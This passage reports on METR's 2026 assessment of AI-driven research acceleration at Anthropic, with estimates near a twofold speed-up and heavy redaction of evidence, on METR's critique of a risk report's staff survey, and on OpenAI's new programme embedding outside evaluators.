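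METR then spent 11 weeks, from August to October, examining whether AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR had access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics, and researchers who could explain them. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself and was not given the chance.

Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, but they wouldn't have been surprised by a rate of 1.3 or 3 times. The main estimate from Anthropic's capability index was 1.9 times. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that this estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other ways of analysing the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when the analysis included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of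 the current acceleration to AI assistance.

Anthropic's own threshold, a doubling, falls within that range. In August, the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less sure in its private report. Brinsa reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that report, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. With this much uncertainty, whether a company is judged to have crossed a threshold can depend on how it words its estimate.

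Readers can't check much of this for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and used that right on most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could reveal that Anthropic had removed something and whether a conclusion depended on it. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. METR replied that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

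Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate quoted by thezvi, strongly suspected that the missing evidence included loss figures, but he had no inside knowledge. Anthropic published its loss curve a month after METR's assessment appeared. OpenAI had published its own in November, though Pachocki acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer view of the company's position.

Outside review has already caught errors. METR (2026) examined the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report, which relied partly on a staff survey. METR found that the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, and it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

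OpenAI began its own programme in November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first outside groups to work inside the company. They will assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring, under rules on secure on-site work, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. This arrangement would also let them compare Astra with the unreleased model on identical text, then test both on dangerous tasks.
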